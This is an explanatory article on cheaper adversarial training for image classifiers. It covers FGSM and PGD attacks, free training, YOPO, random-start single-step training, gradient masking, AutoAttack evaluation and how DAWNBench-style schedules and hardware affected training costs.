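# Cheaper adversarial training and robust overfitting

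## What adversarial training does and why it costs so much

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. Researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny, deliberate change to an input can make an accurate network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier in the ordinary way. It labelled 95% of its test images correctly, but none after they changed each pixel by a few brightness levels. An input changed like this is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training, against the network's current weights, and trains the network to label them correctly.

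Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but it is slow because generating the adversarial examples takes more computation than learning from them. Since 2019, researchers have greatly reduced the computation it needs and made the resulting models more robust. We need some definitions before we can ask how much of that progress came from new ideas, better engineering or more computing power.

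### The budget and the objective

A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard rule lets an attacker change any number of pixels, but each colour value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. If δ is the list of changes, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. The literature therefore calls ε an ℓ∞ budget.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input shifts by ε in the direction that increases the output, the output rises by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each shifts by only ε, and even a small 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. They argued that neural networks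 behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

The usual budget depends on the dataset:

- MNIST is a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Its budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is tolerable only because the pixels are nearly all black or white.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and the usual budget is 8/255. Most of the experiments that matter here use it.
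- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size and number in a hundred classes, with the same budget.
- SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs.
- ImageNet has about 1.3 million larger training photographs in a thousand classes. Budgets of 2/255 or 4/255 are common.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem. For training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the objective becomes

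$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the network's weights to lower that loss. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed change can fool the network on that image, whatever method an attacker uses.

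Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. In practice, the training program finds a δ that makes the loss fairly high, holds it fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on the altered image. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this step goes in the right direction if δ is the true maximum and the loss is smooth, but neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily when they trained this way.

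### Two attacks, step by step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the inner maximum with one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)).$$

The gradient here has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no allowed change would raise it more.

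Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient before each. After every step it clips the total change back into the budget:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y))\big).$$

(The name is confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the negative of the loss.) PGD-7 means seven steps.

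Take an image of two pixels with values 100 and 150, a budget of 8 levels, and some invented gradients. At the clean image the gradient is (0.30, −0.02). FGSM brightens the first pixel by 8 and darkens the second by 8, which gives (108, 142). The second pixel moves as far as the first although its gradient is fifteen times smaller. PGD-3 with steps of 3 levels goes like this:

| Step | Gradient at current image | Total change before clipping | After clipping | Image |
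|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, −0.02) | (+3, −3) | (+3, −3) | (103, 147) |
| 2 | (0.25, +0.10) | (+6, 0) | (+6, 0) | (106, 150) |
| 3 | (0.20, +0.12) | (+9, +3) | (+8, +3) | (108, 153) |

The second pixel's gradient changes sign a few levels away from the clean image. PGD then reverses the direction in which it changes the pixel, whereas FGSM has already changed it by the full budget in what may be the wrong direction. The gap between the two attacks therefore depends on how curved the loss is within the budget.

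For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each with ε = 8, from a random starting point inside the budget. For MNIST they used 40 steps. To check that PGD was solving the inner problem reasonably well, they ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but reached very similar losses. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

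### Counting the cost

Networks train on batches, small groups of images. For each batch, ordinary training makes one forward pass, which computes the predictions and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient for updating the weights. Each PGD step also needs one of each, because the previous step changed the image and the old gradient no longer applies. The steps have to run one after another, and the program still has to update the weights after the last one. PGD-K training therefore needs K + 1 passes of each kind, compared with one for ordinary training and two for FGSM training. *SORA* (2026), a paper on single-step methods, likewise lists 3 passes of each kind for PGD-2 and 11 for PGD-10.

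Measured times come out somewhat lower than K + 1. An attack step needs only the gradient for the image and can skip the one for the weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which estimates costs for language models, puts a forward pass plus an input-gradient pass at about 4ND operations for N weights and D tokens of text. A full training pass takes about 6ND in that style of accounting. If the same proportions hold for image networks, PGD-K training should cost 1 + 2K/3 times as much as ordinary training. The timings that Shafahi and colleagues published allow a check:

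| Training | K + 1 rule | With cheaper attack steps | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD-7, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| PGD-7, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

All three measurements fall between the two estimates. K + 1 is the correct number of gradient computations, but it slightly overestimates the time.

Adversarially training the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues took about four days on one Titan X graphics card. ImageNet required far more computing power. Shafahi and colleagues cited two groups that had done adversarial training on it by 2019, one with 53 P100 processors and the other with 128 of the newer V100s. Few university groups could do such a run even once, let alone the dozens of times that testing a new idea usually takes.

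### Why researchers gave up on the one-step attack

FGSM training came first and needs only two gradient computations per batch. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses. Its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this was the same attack they had used in training.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied one-step training to ImageNet, using a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability. At a budget of 8 levels, the trained network classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack. Under the stronger, iterated version, it classified 3.0% correctly, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

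They also found that a network trained and tested with FGSM scored higher on attacked images (88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%). Their explanation, which they called label leaking, is that FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction and leaves a simple, predictable pattern that the network can learn to identify the label from.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave a more general explanation. A network can get a low loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient no longer points toward a harmful perturbation. The second outcome, called gradient masking, weakens the attack without making the network safer, because the errors still exist even though gradients no longer lead to them.

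Tramèr and colleagues drew their evidence from the adversarially trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. They compared the perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack, and found that their average cosine similarity dropped from 0.13 on an undefended network to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. More telling, perturbations computed with full access to the trained network's weights caused 26.6% errors, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network, without any access to those weights, caused 36.3%.

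Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, where networks trained on FGSM had no robustness to PGD. With small budgets, they found FGSM a reasonable substitute for PGD, since the loss is then close to linear. The matter looked settled from 2017 until *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived the one-step attack with a different starting point.

### The tests of 2018

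Multi-step training makes this shortcut harder to use. To weaken PGD-7, a network would have to produce misleading gradients at seven steps in a row, from a new random start each time the attack runs. This argument is plausible but not a proof, so outside testing was important.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed robustness even to attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that attackers couldn't use. Some put a non-differentiable operation in front of the network, some added randomness at test time, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues worked around each obstacle with techniques such as replacing the non-differentiable part with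 a smooth approximation during the backward pass only, or averaging gradients over the randomness. They broke six defences completely and one partially, reducing four of the seven to 0% accuracy.

The two defenses that did not depend on bad gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, roughly what its paper had claimed. This is the main reason it became the reference method. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) still describes PGD as the default choice for adversarial training.

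Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masked gradients. Gradients may be masked if one-step attacks beat multi-step attacks, or if attackers without access to the network beat those with access. Other signs are that attacks with no limit on perturbation size fail to bring accuracy to zero, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

### Measuring robustness

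Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a given attack. If an attack fails on an image, a better one may still succeed, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same weights and perturbation budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

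More steps do not always fix the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the loss it usually maximizes. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to follow. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests had a robust accuracy of 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

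That set is AutoAttack, and it has four parts:

- A version of PGD on cross-entropy that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- The same algorithm with a different loss: the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a chosen wrong class, divided by a gap among the network's top scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so high confidence cannot flatten it. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
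- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are fixed, so researchers cannot tune the test to favour their own defence, even by accident.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The ranking also changed. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the one with the highest reported accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, while the most robust under AutoAttack fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%. The original network of Mądry and colleagues dropped from 47.04% to 44.04%, and eight of the top ten defences lost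 between 2.5 and 4.6 points. A PGD figure from one paper is therefore not comparable with an AutoAttack figure from another, since the difference in attack can account for a two-point gain.

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used benchmark in the field, is based on AutoAttack. AutoAttack too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard lists a "best known accuracy" for each network beside the AutoAttack result.

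### Training vocabulary and three ways to save

An epoch is one pass over the training set. A learning-rate schedule determines how large the weight updates are at each stage of training. Many schedules cut the rate tenfold at set epochs, while cyclic schedules raise it and then lower it over a short run. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out data instead of the last one. Weight averaging replaces the latest weights with their running average over training and needs no extra gradient computations.

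Early stopping requires a criterion for choosing the best checkpoint. Goodfellow and colleagues already used the error on attacked validation images, because the clean error had flattened and was little help. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes networks trained with PGD-20 and stopped by clean accuracy. The two criteria can pick different checkpoints.

Training time is roughly the number of gradient computations per batch, times the number of batches, times the seconds each computation takes, so reducing any of the three saves time.

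**Fewer gradient computations per batch** can come from a shorter attack, or from one that reuses gradients from the weight update, as in the free training of Shafahi and colleagues. Of the three, only this narrows the gap between robust and ordinary training. By the K + 1 rule, removing the whole overhead of PGD-7 makes training at most eight times faster, so a larger speed-up must have come partly from something else.

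A good learning-rate schedule can reach the same accuracy in fewer passes over the data. Wong and colleagues borrowed cyclic learning rates from a competition in fast standard training. Because these schedules speed up standard training too, a claim that robust training now takes only as much compute as standard training depends on which standard run is used for comparison.

**Faster hardware arithmetic.** Mixed-precision training does much of its computation with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and newer processors are faster at any precision. *ExGrad* (2026) reports that PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 takes 44.2 seconds per epoch on a single H100 at full 32-bit precision. At that rate, 200 epochs would take about two and a half hours, compared with four days for the PGD-7 run on the Titan X. The processor accounts for only part of this speedup, because the newer network is also much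 narrower. None of it comes from the attack, which is three steps longer.

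## Free adversarial training, which uses each gradient twice

PGD training leaves unused many of the gradients that its backward passes could compute. A backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer it can compute a gradient for the layer's weights and another for the layer's input, and it needs the input gradient to continue to the previous layer. An attack step uses only the gradient for the image, while the training step that follows uses only the gradients for the weights and stops before reaching the image. Shafahi and colleagues saw that a single pass can supply both, because continuing to the image takes just one more layer of computation. They called the resulting method free adversarial training.

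### The algorithm

Because one backward pass computes both gradients, the program has already used the batch to update the weights by the time it can apply the gradient for the images. The same images would not normally come up again until the next epoch. Shafahi and colleagues therefore trained on each batch m times in a row, which they called minibatch replay. They also divided the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of weight updates the same.

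The program starts with random weights θ and a perturbation δ of zero. For each batch it repeats four steps m times:

1. Add δ to the images and run a forward pass to get the loss.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient g_θ for the weights and the gradient g_x for the images.
3. Update the weights: θ ← θ − τ·g_θ, where τ is the learning rate.
4. Update the perturbation: δ ← clip(δ + ε·sign(g_x)), with the same clipping as in PGD.

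It then loads the next batch without resetting δ, so the first update on each new batch uses perturbations fitted to the previous batch's images. Wong and colleagues later saw little reason to think these would suit the new images, and suspected that any non-zero starting point would work.

With m = 8, the perturbation has taken seven steps on the current images by the last weight update, as many as in PGD-7. But each step moves a colour value by the full ε, whereas Mądry and colleagues used steps a quarter of that size. Since δ starts at zero, each of its entries is always −ε, 0 or +ε. If an entry is at +8 levels and its gradient turns negative and stays negative, the next two replays move it to 0 and then to −8.

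PGD-7 also runs all its steps against one fixed set of weights and trains only on the final image, while free training updates the weights between steps and trains on every intermediate image. Step 4 uses a gradient computed with the weights from before step 3, so the attack is always one update out of date.

### Counting the passes

Wong and colleagues count 205 nominal epochs each for the published CIFAR-10 runs of PGD-7 and free training. The table shows what happens to one training image over such a run. A "pass" means one forward pass plus one backward pass.

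| | Ordinary training | PGD-7 | Free, m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the image's batch comes up | 205 | 205 | about 26 |
| Passes each time | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Total passes | 205 | 1,640 | about 205 |
| Weight updates that use the image | 205 | 205 | about 205 |

By this count, free training should be eight times faster than PGD-7. Shafahi and colleagues measured 785 minutes for free training and 5,418 for PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9. Ordinary training took 780 minutes. Wong and colleagues ran the published code for both methods on their own hardware and got a ratio of 7.4. Both ratios are below eight because the K + 1 rule slightly overestimates how long PGD training takes.

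### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shafahi and colleagues used several values of m to train the same type of network as Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under PGD-20 at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
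| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 | 69.20% | 15.37% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.64% | 767 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 | 59.27% | 25.15% | 776 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 had robust accuracy one point higher than PGD-7 and clean accuracy 1.3 points lower. Over five runs, its robust accuracy under PGD-20 with 20 random restarts averaged 46.49%, with a standard deviation of only 0.19. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), by a different group, reports a similar 46.13% for CIFAR-10, and 25.37% for CIFAR-100, using a slightly larger network.

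Raising m from 2 to 8 increases robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 13 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points. Raising it further to 10 lowers both. Adding steps to PGD involves a similar trade-off, but each step also adds training time. On CIFAR-100, PGD-2 reached 17.08% robust accuracy in 2,053 minutes, while free training with m = 4 reached 20.64% in 767 minutes.

Free adversarial training uses less compute than PGD training, yet on CIFAR-100 it was surprisingly more accurate, by three points of robust accuracy and two of clean accuracy. One possible reason is that long PGD runs tend to lose robustness late in training, as researchers found the following year, and free training's 26 passes over the data may be too few for this to happen.

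### Checking for masked gradients

A coarse attack with full-budget steps closely resembles FGSM, and FGSM training had produced networks that only seemed robust. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attacked their m = 8 network in several other ways. Using a hundred PGD steps instead of twenty lowered its accuracy from 46.82% to 46.19%. Ten random restarts of PGD-20 lowered it to 46.33%. A different loss, based on the difference between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, gave 46.60% after a hundred steps. If the gradients had been misleading, at least one of these attacks should have found many more errors.

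They also plotted the loss around two test images. The surface was smooth, and the loss changed most along the direction of the attack, as in the PGD-7 network. When they let the attack change pixels by up to 30 levels, the altered images came to resemble the class the network mistook them for. This also happens with networks trained with PGD.

Two images are a small sample, and the obvious missing test was an attack that doesn't use gradients. Shafahi and colleagues argued that such attacks do worse than PGD against adversarially trained networks, but they conceded that these attacks do better when a defence masks its gradients, and it was not yet clear whether free training did this. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, have since used AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. They measured 44.3% accuracy under attack for both free training and plain PGD training, though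 free training's clean accuracy was ten points lower.

Free training can produce robust models, but according to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it is also prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of nearly all robustness during training.

### ImageNet on one workstation

The speedup mattered most on ImageNet, where earlier groups had needed large clusters. Shafahi and colleagues trained each of their networks, all standard mid-sized ResNet-50s, in under 50 hours on one machine with four P100 GPUs. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the best network used m = 4 and correctly labelled 64.4% of clean images and 43.4% of images attacked with PGD-100. An ordinary network correctly labelled 76.0% and 0.04%.

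These results are hard to set beside those of the earlier groups, who had trained against attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. For a direct comparison, Shafahi and colleagues ran PGD-2 training themselves at a budget of 4/255:

| Training | Clean | Robust (PGD-100) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 4, ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 3,016 |
| PGD-2, ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 10,435 |
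| Free, m = 4, ResNet-152 | 64.4% | 36.0% | about 7,200 |

The last training time is an estimate based on their remark that the larger network takes about 2.4 times as long. They called the PGD-2 result only slightly better, but free training on ImageNet was substantially worse, by 4.5 points of robust accuracy and four of clean accuracy. Using a network with three times as many layers recovers almost all of this loss, but it reduces the speed-up over PGD-2 from 3.5 times to about 1.4, and the larger network is also slower to use.

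### What replay costs

Replay is the most likely cause of that loss. With m = 4, the 92 nominal epochs of the ImageNet run amount to 23 passes over the data, and with m = 8 they would amount to fewer than 12. Robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 fell from 43.4% with m = 4 to 40.0% with m = 8, whereas on CIFAR-10 it was still rising at m = 8. Training repeatedly on the same few images also risks making the network forget what it learned from earlier ones. In the worst case that Shafahi and colleagues considered, all the informative images of one class are in the first few batches, and the network sees none of them for the rest of the epoch.

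To measure the effect of replay alone, they trained CIFAR networks with replay and no attack. Clean accuracy dropped a little for small m and steeply for large m, with larger drops on CIFAR-100. Even at m = 16, it stayed above the 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.87% on CIFAR-100 that PGD-7 networks reach. Replay at the values of m they used therefore explains only part of the clean accuracy lost in free training. Most of the rest is probably the loss that usually comes with training for robustness.

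Using one pass for two jobs can also cause problems. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied the trick to a method that mixes adversarial examples into ordinary training to improve recognition. At first the loss stopped being a valid number. Mei and colleagues suspected batch normalization, a layer that rescales its values using the current batch's statistics during training and stored averages at test time. Attack programs normally use the stored averages, while training passes use the batch statistics. Using batch statistics throughout removed the inconsistency, but it let information about labels leak between images in the same batch, so they had to shuffle images between groups to prevent that.

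### YOPO: attacking through the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, found another way to avoid full passes in the same year. They started from a result in control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle, but the chain rule is enough to explain the method, known as YOPO. The perturbation enters the network only through its first layer f₀. The gradient for the perturbation is therefore a product of two factors:

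$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta), \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_0}.$$

Computing p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, takes a full pass through the network. The other factor involves only the first layer and takes very little compute. YOPO-m-n computes p once, holds it fixed for n attack steps, and repeats this m times, so YOPO-5-3 takes 15 attack steps with five full passes. Holding p fixed is a good approximation as long as the later layers respond almost linearly to such small changes.

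Like free training, YOPO uses the full passes to train the weights. It adds up the weight gradients from all m rounds and applies them in a single update, so all the attack steps on a batch use the same weights. FreeLB later did the same for language models. Zhang and colleagues preferred a single update because their optimizer uses momentum, a running average of recent gradients. They warned of serious overfitting if that average builds up over several versions of one batch. Apart from the delayed update, they wrote, free training is essentially YOPO with n = 1.

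They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-34:

| Training | Clean | Robust (PGD-20) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 |
| PGD-5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was a percentage point more robust than free training and took about 70% as long. Shafahi and colleagues replied that YOPO's larger network and batch size of 256 both raise robustness. When they used the same network and batch size, with m = 10, free training reached 48.03% against YOPO's 47.98%, a difference of five images in a test set of 10,000.

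YOPO-5-3's lead in training time is also doubtful. It ran for 40 epochs of five full passes each, or 200 passes per image. Free training made about 205 if it ran at its published length. These counts are nearly equal, so most of the gap in minutes probably came from the software, since Zhang and colleagues timed free training with its authors' own code.

### Where the savings came from

Training with YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times faster than with PGD-10, partly because Zhang and colleagues trained the YOPO networks for 40 epochs and the PGD networks for 105. Each epoch took about 12 minutes with YOPO and about 26 with PGD-10. The faster attack therefore accounts for a factor of 2.2 in the speedup, and the smaller number of epochs accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6.

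Free training had no such help. On CIFAR-10 it made as many weight updates as PGD-7, with the same type of network and the same hyperparameters. Its attack was also a standard sequence of clipped sign steps, and backpropagation could already compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. The saving came entirely from using both gradients, which Shafahi and colleagues made possible by replaying each minibatch. Newer methods still reuse gradients this way. *SORA* compares the image gradient from the weight update with the attack's own gradient and uses the comparison to set the size of the next batch's attack steps, which adds almost no computation.

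However, replay reuses images as well as gradients, and PGD training can also save time by making fewer passes over the data. PGD-7 with an eighth of the epochs needs as many passes through the network and over the data as free training with m = 8. Wong and colleagues later made nearly this comparison with a cyclic learning rate. With that schedule, free training was no faster, since both methods needed ten passes over the data and about 17 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

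## Single-step training with a random start

Free training and FGSM training both use full-budget attack steps, but of the two, only free training produces networks that resist PGD. Wong and colleagues attributed the difference to free training's non-zero starting point. If they were right, the replays were unnecessary, and one step from a random point might be enough.

### The method

For each batch, the program does the following:

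1. Draw a random perturbation δ, with every entry uniform between −ε and ε.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on x + δ to get the gradient g for the images.
3. Take one step and clip: δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g)), with α = 1.25ε.
4. Run a second forward and backward pass on the new x + δ and update the weights.

This takes two passes per batch, the same as plain FGSM training.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, the step is 10 levels. If a colour value has a positive gradient and a random start of +3, the step moves it to +13 and clipping brings it back to +8. A start of −6 ends at +4. Every start above −2 ends at +8, so about 62% of the colour values use the full budget and the others end between +2 and +8.

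With a step of 16 levels, even an entry that starts at −8 ends at +8. Every entry then has the full size, as in plain FGSM, and the random start affects only where the program computes the gradient.

### Which starts and steps work

Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several starts and step sizes, for 30 epochs each. They attacked the trained networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts and averaged the results over three training runs. Each run took about 12 minutes.

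| Start | Step | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Changing only the starting perturbation raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%. Starting from the leftover perturbation worked almost as well as starting from a random one, which supports their guess about free training. Lengthening the step to 10 levels added two percentage points, but steps longer than 11 levels brought robust accuracy back to zero.

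Both zeros in the table result from catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues partly rescued such runs by attacking one training batch with PGD-5 after each epoch and stopping when accuracy under that attack collapsed. With early stopping, the zero start reached 38.86% robust accuracy and the 16-level step reached 40.38%, but clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases, probably because training stopped about two-thirds of the way through, while the learning rate was still high.

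A random start was not new. Tramèr and colleagues had tried one in 2017, but theirs moved each pixel by exactly ε/2 up or down, and then took a step of ε/2. The total change to a pixel could therefore only be −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with ten training runs of each:

| Start | Step | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
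| ±ε/2 (Tramèr and colleagues) | ε/2 | 34.58% | 36.06 |
| ±ε/2 | ε | 26.53% | 32.48 |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε/2 | 72.92% | 10.40 |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε | 86.21% | 0.75 |

A standard deviation larger than the average means the 2017 version worked in some runs and failed badly in others. Someone who tried it a few times could reasonably have given up on it. So the new idea in 2020, drawing the start from the whole budget and taking a longer step, was quite small.

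Even the random start may be unnecessary. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* describes FGSM training from the clean image with the step size reduced to 7/255. With early stopping, this method reached 45.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

### An exact check on MNIST

Researchers had mistaken FGSM-trained networks for robust ones before, so resistance to PGD attacks was not fully convincing evidence. Wong and colleagues also trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one with their method and one with PGD-40. They then used mixed-integer linear programming, which can establish whether any allowed change to a given image makes a network misclassify it. Masked gradients cannot distort the result because this method does not use an attack.

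| Training | PGD attack, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = 0.1 | PGD attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40 | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| Single step | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

At ε = 0.1 the two networks are equally robust, and PGD missed at most one error per hundred images. But the networks were trained for ε = 0.3, where the exact computation was too large to finish. It was also too large for any network trained on a bigger dataset.

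Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack at 0.3 on both groups' published MNIST networks. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 88.77% to 82.93% for the single-step network, but only from 89.62% to 88.50% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The networks may differ in more than their training attack, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the match at 0.1 does not hold at 0.3.

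The single-step network held up better on CIFAR-10. It kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its robustness there is real. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04%, and the one from free training kept 41.47%.

### DAWNBench and fast ordinary training

Wong and colleagues got the rest of their speed-up from methods used in DAWNBench, a competition in ordinary training run by Stanford University's DAWN research project. It ranked entries by the time or money they needed to reach a fixed accuracy. The target was 94% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the correct class had to be among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 93% of the images.

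Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* that the organisers chose to measure time to a fixed accuracy because it reflects both speed and accuracy. Time per epoch can mislead, since many tricks make each epoch faster but leave the network less accurate.

The first round of DAWNBench ended in April 2018. *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (Petrik, 2018) reports that the best training time on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 2 hours 31 minutes to 2 minutes 54 seconds. That comparison overstates how much the methods improved, since the first entry used one P100 processor and the last used eight of the newer V100s.

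Entries on the same type of machine give a cleaner comparison. In a Stanford DAWN results table, an entry from January 2018 took 1 hour 8 minutes and cost $3.46 on a rented Amazon server with a single V100. An April 2018 entry on the same type of server took 5 minutes 41 seconds and cost $0.29, a twelvefold speedup with no extra hardware. The eight-processor entry halved the time again but cost $1.18, four times as much.

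Ben Johnson, a student of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the 5-minute entry. Cambridge Network's *Myrtle.ai sets new deep learning standard* attributes his time to mixed precision, a smaller network and higher learning rates. Wong and colleagues made the same three changes to adversarial training.

High learning rates can make the loss diverge early in training because the weight updates are large. A cyclic schedule avoids this by starting the rate at zero and raising it gradually. *Super-Convergence* (2017), by Leslie Smith and Nicholay Topin, describes networks that trained about ten times faster with one such cycle and a very high maximum learning rate. Smith and Topin found that large rates also act as regularization by discouraging the network from fitting quirks of the training images, so other forms of regularization have to be reduced.

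*Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes how fast.ai used this schedule. When Howard's team entered, the fastest time was a little over an hour. The cyclic schedule cut the training time of a 50-layer network to about 15 minutes, and an 18-layer network did the same task in 10. Howard concluded that algorithmic creativity matters more than hardware speed.

The organisers' own experiments only partly support him. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) examines which techniques mattered in the top CIFAR-10 entry. The entry needed the cyclic schedule and large batches, but also software for low-precision arithmetic and processors with 16-bit units.

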